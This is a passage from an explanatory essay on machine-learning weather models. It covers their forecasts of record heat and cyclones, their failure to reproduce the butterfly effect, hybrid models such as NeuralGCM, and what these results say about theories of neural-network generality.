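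### Records

A local record can be well within the range of the global data, so forecasting one is a milder test than forecasting the withheld cyclones. Zhang and colleagues collected about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. ECMWF's physics model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast length. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if something limited how far their forecasts could go beyond it. The networks also tended to fail on the same events, despite their different designs.

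Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, reply that this comparison is unfair because training on squared error favours averages. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40°C and a 70 percent chance of 35°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 36.5°C, which is below a record of 38°C. A single run of a physics model follows one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts the record.

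They instead compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in this table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. FGN is a newer model related to GenCast.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
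|---|---|---|
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics | – | 39–45% |

This is good evidence that much of the earlier gap came from comparing averages with single runs. However, the study covers only heat in one year, and heat that appeared in a model's training data from after 2017 would still count as a record.

Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN predicted the paths of about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics ensemble did, but FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds. Training on more suitable data may fix this. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones, and its forecasts of their paths, strength and size are as accurate as those that leading operational models make at least a day later, according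 to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026).

### The missing butterfly effect

In the Lorenz system, each thousandfold gain in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by the same amount. In the atmosphere, each gain adds less time than the one before, because smaller errors grow faster. Tiny errors in storm clouds grow within hours, spread to larger scales and spoil forecasts of even the planet-wide pattern after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect.

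In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In a physics model, the differences grew explosively. In the neural network Pangu-Weather, their energy only tripled in three days, which left it about 100,000 times too small. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. It behaved fairly realistically when the differences were as large as today's uncertainty, so the flaw does little harm to current forecasts.

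In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig tested six models, including GraphCast, GenCast and the transformers Pangu-Weather and Aurora. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some did show fast error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on the type of processor. Selz and Craig concluded that the models' size and architecture were "largely irrelevant" and blamed the training data.

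Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that explanation on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design and loss on different amounts of detail. Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. In networks that received all the detail, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the true system, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

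Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. It consists of four networks with different time steps. Its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the one-hour step, and small errors begin to grow fast as the step shrinks. Some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. The one-hour network also produces small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, so its error growth may not be realistic.

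More surprisingly, networks can also forecast backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a transformer on ERA5 to predict the previous day's weather. Its forecasts stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information and reversing them magnifies errors. The networks have therefore learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

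### Keeping the physical equations

Hybrid models learn only the part of the physics that is hard to calculate. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced NeuralGCM, in which a conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air. A neural network adds the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid, using the same weights for every column of air. Training adjusts the network while it runs with the solver.

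One gain is more realistic physics. In the atmosphere, kinetic energy tends to pass from small swirls to larger ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this transfer in forecasts by four ensemble models from a single start date. Only NeuralGCM reproduced it, although the other three, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale.

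NeuralGCM's forecasts had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres, and Selz and Craig found that, like the other models, it did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Its solver becomes unstable with time steps longer than about an hour, and its finest grid is about three times coarser than those of most other models. No one has tested whether its built-in equations would let it forecast a Category 5 cyclone after training on data without strong cyclones.

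Modelers can also build smaller amounts of physical knowledge into a network. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes layers that keep the network's outputs within physical limits and that substantially improved its rain forecasts.

### Evidence for and against each view

Changing the training data has mattered more than changing the architecture, which defenders of generality can cite as support. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean restored much of the skill lost by removing local ones, whereas no change of architecture has produced a realistic butterfly effect. But the approximation theorems explain little of this success. They concern how closely a network can approximate a system, and on the simplified atmosphere, the networks that approximated the whole system best made the worst forecasts. The successful weather models approximate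 a simpler system that people created, partly by accident, when they chose the grid, the variables and the time step.

The rival view, that networks match the regularities of the world, better explains why 40 years of data are enough. A network that applies the same weights everywhere can use a storm over Florida to learn about one over Dubai. The match also has a drawback, because networks learn broad, smooth patterns more readily than fine ones, which contributes to their underestimates of extreme rain. But all the leading designs share this spatial structure, so we can't tell from weather forecasting how well a universal network without it would do.

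Landgrebe and Smith can cite the withheld cyclones as support, since the networks failed without warning on cases outside their training distribution. They can also keep calling a ten-day forecast a partial emulation. Their stronger claim, that nobody can adequately model complex systems, fits weather forecasting less well. The atmosphere is chaotic, the sun constantly drives it, and its climate is changing, yet both equations and networks forecast it well enough for people to plan evacuations.
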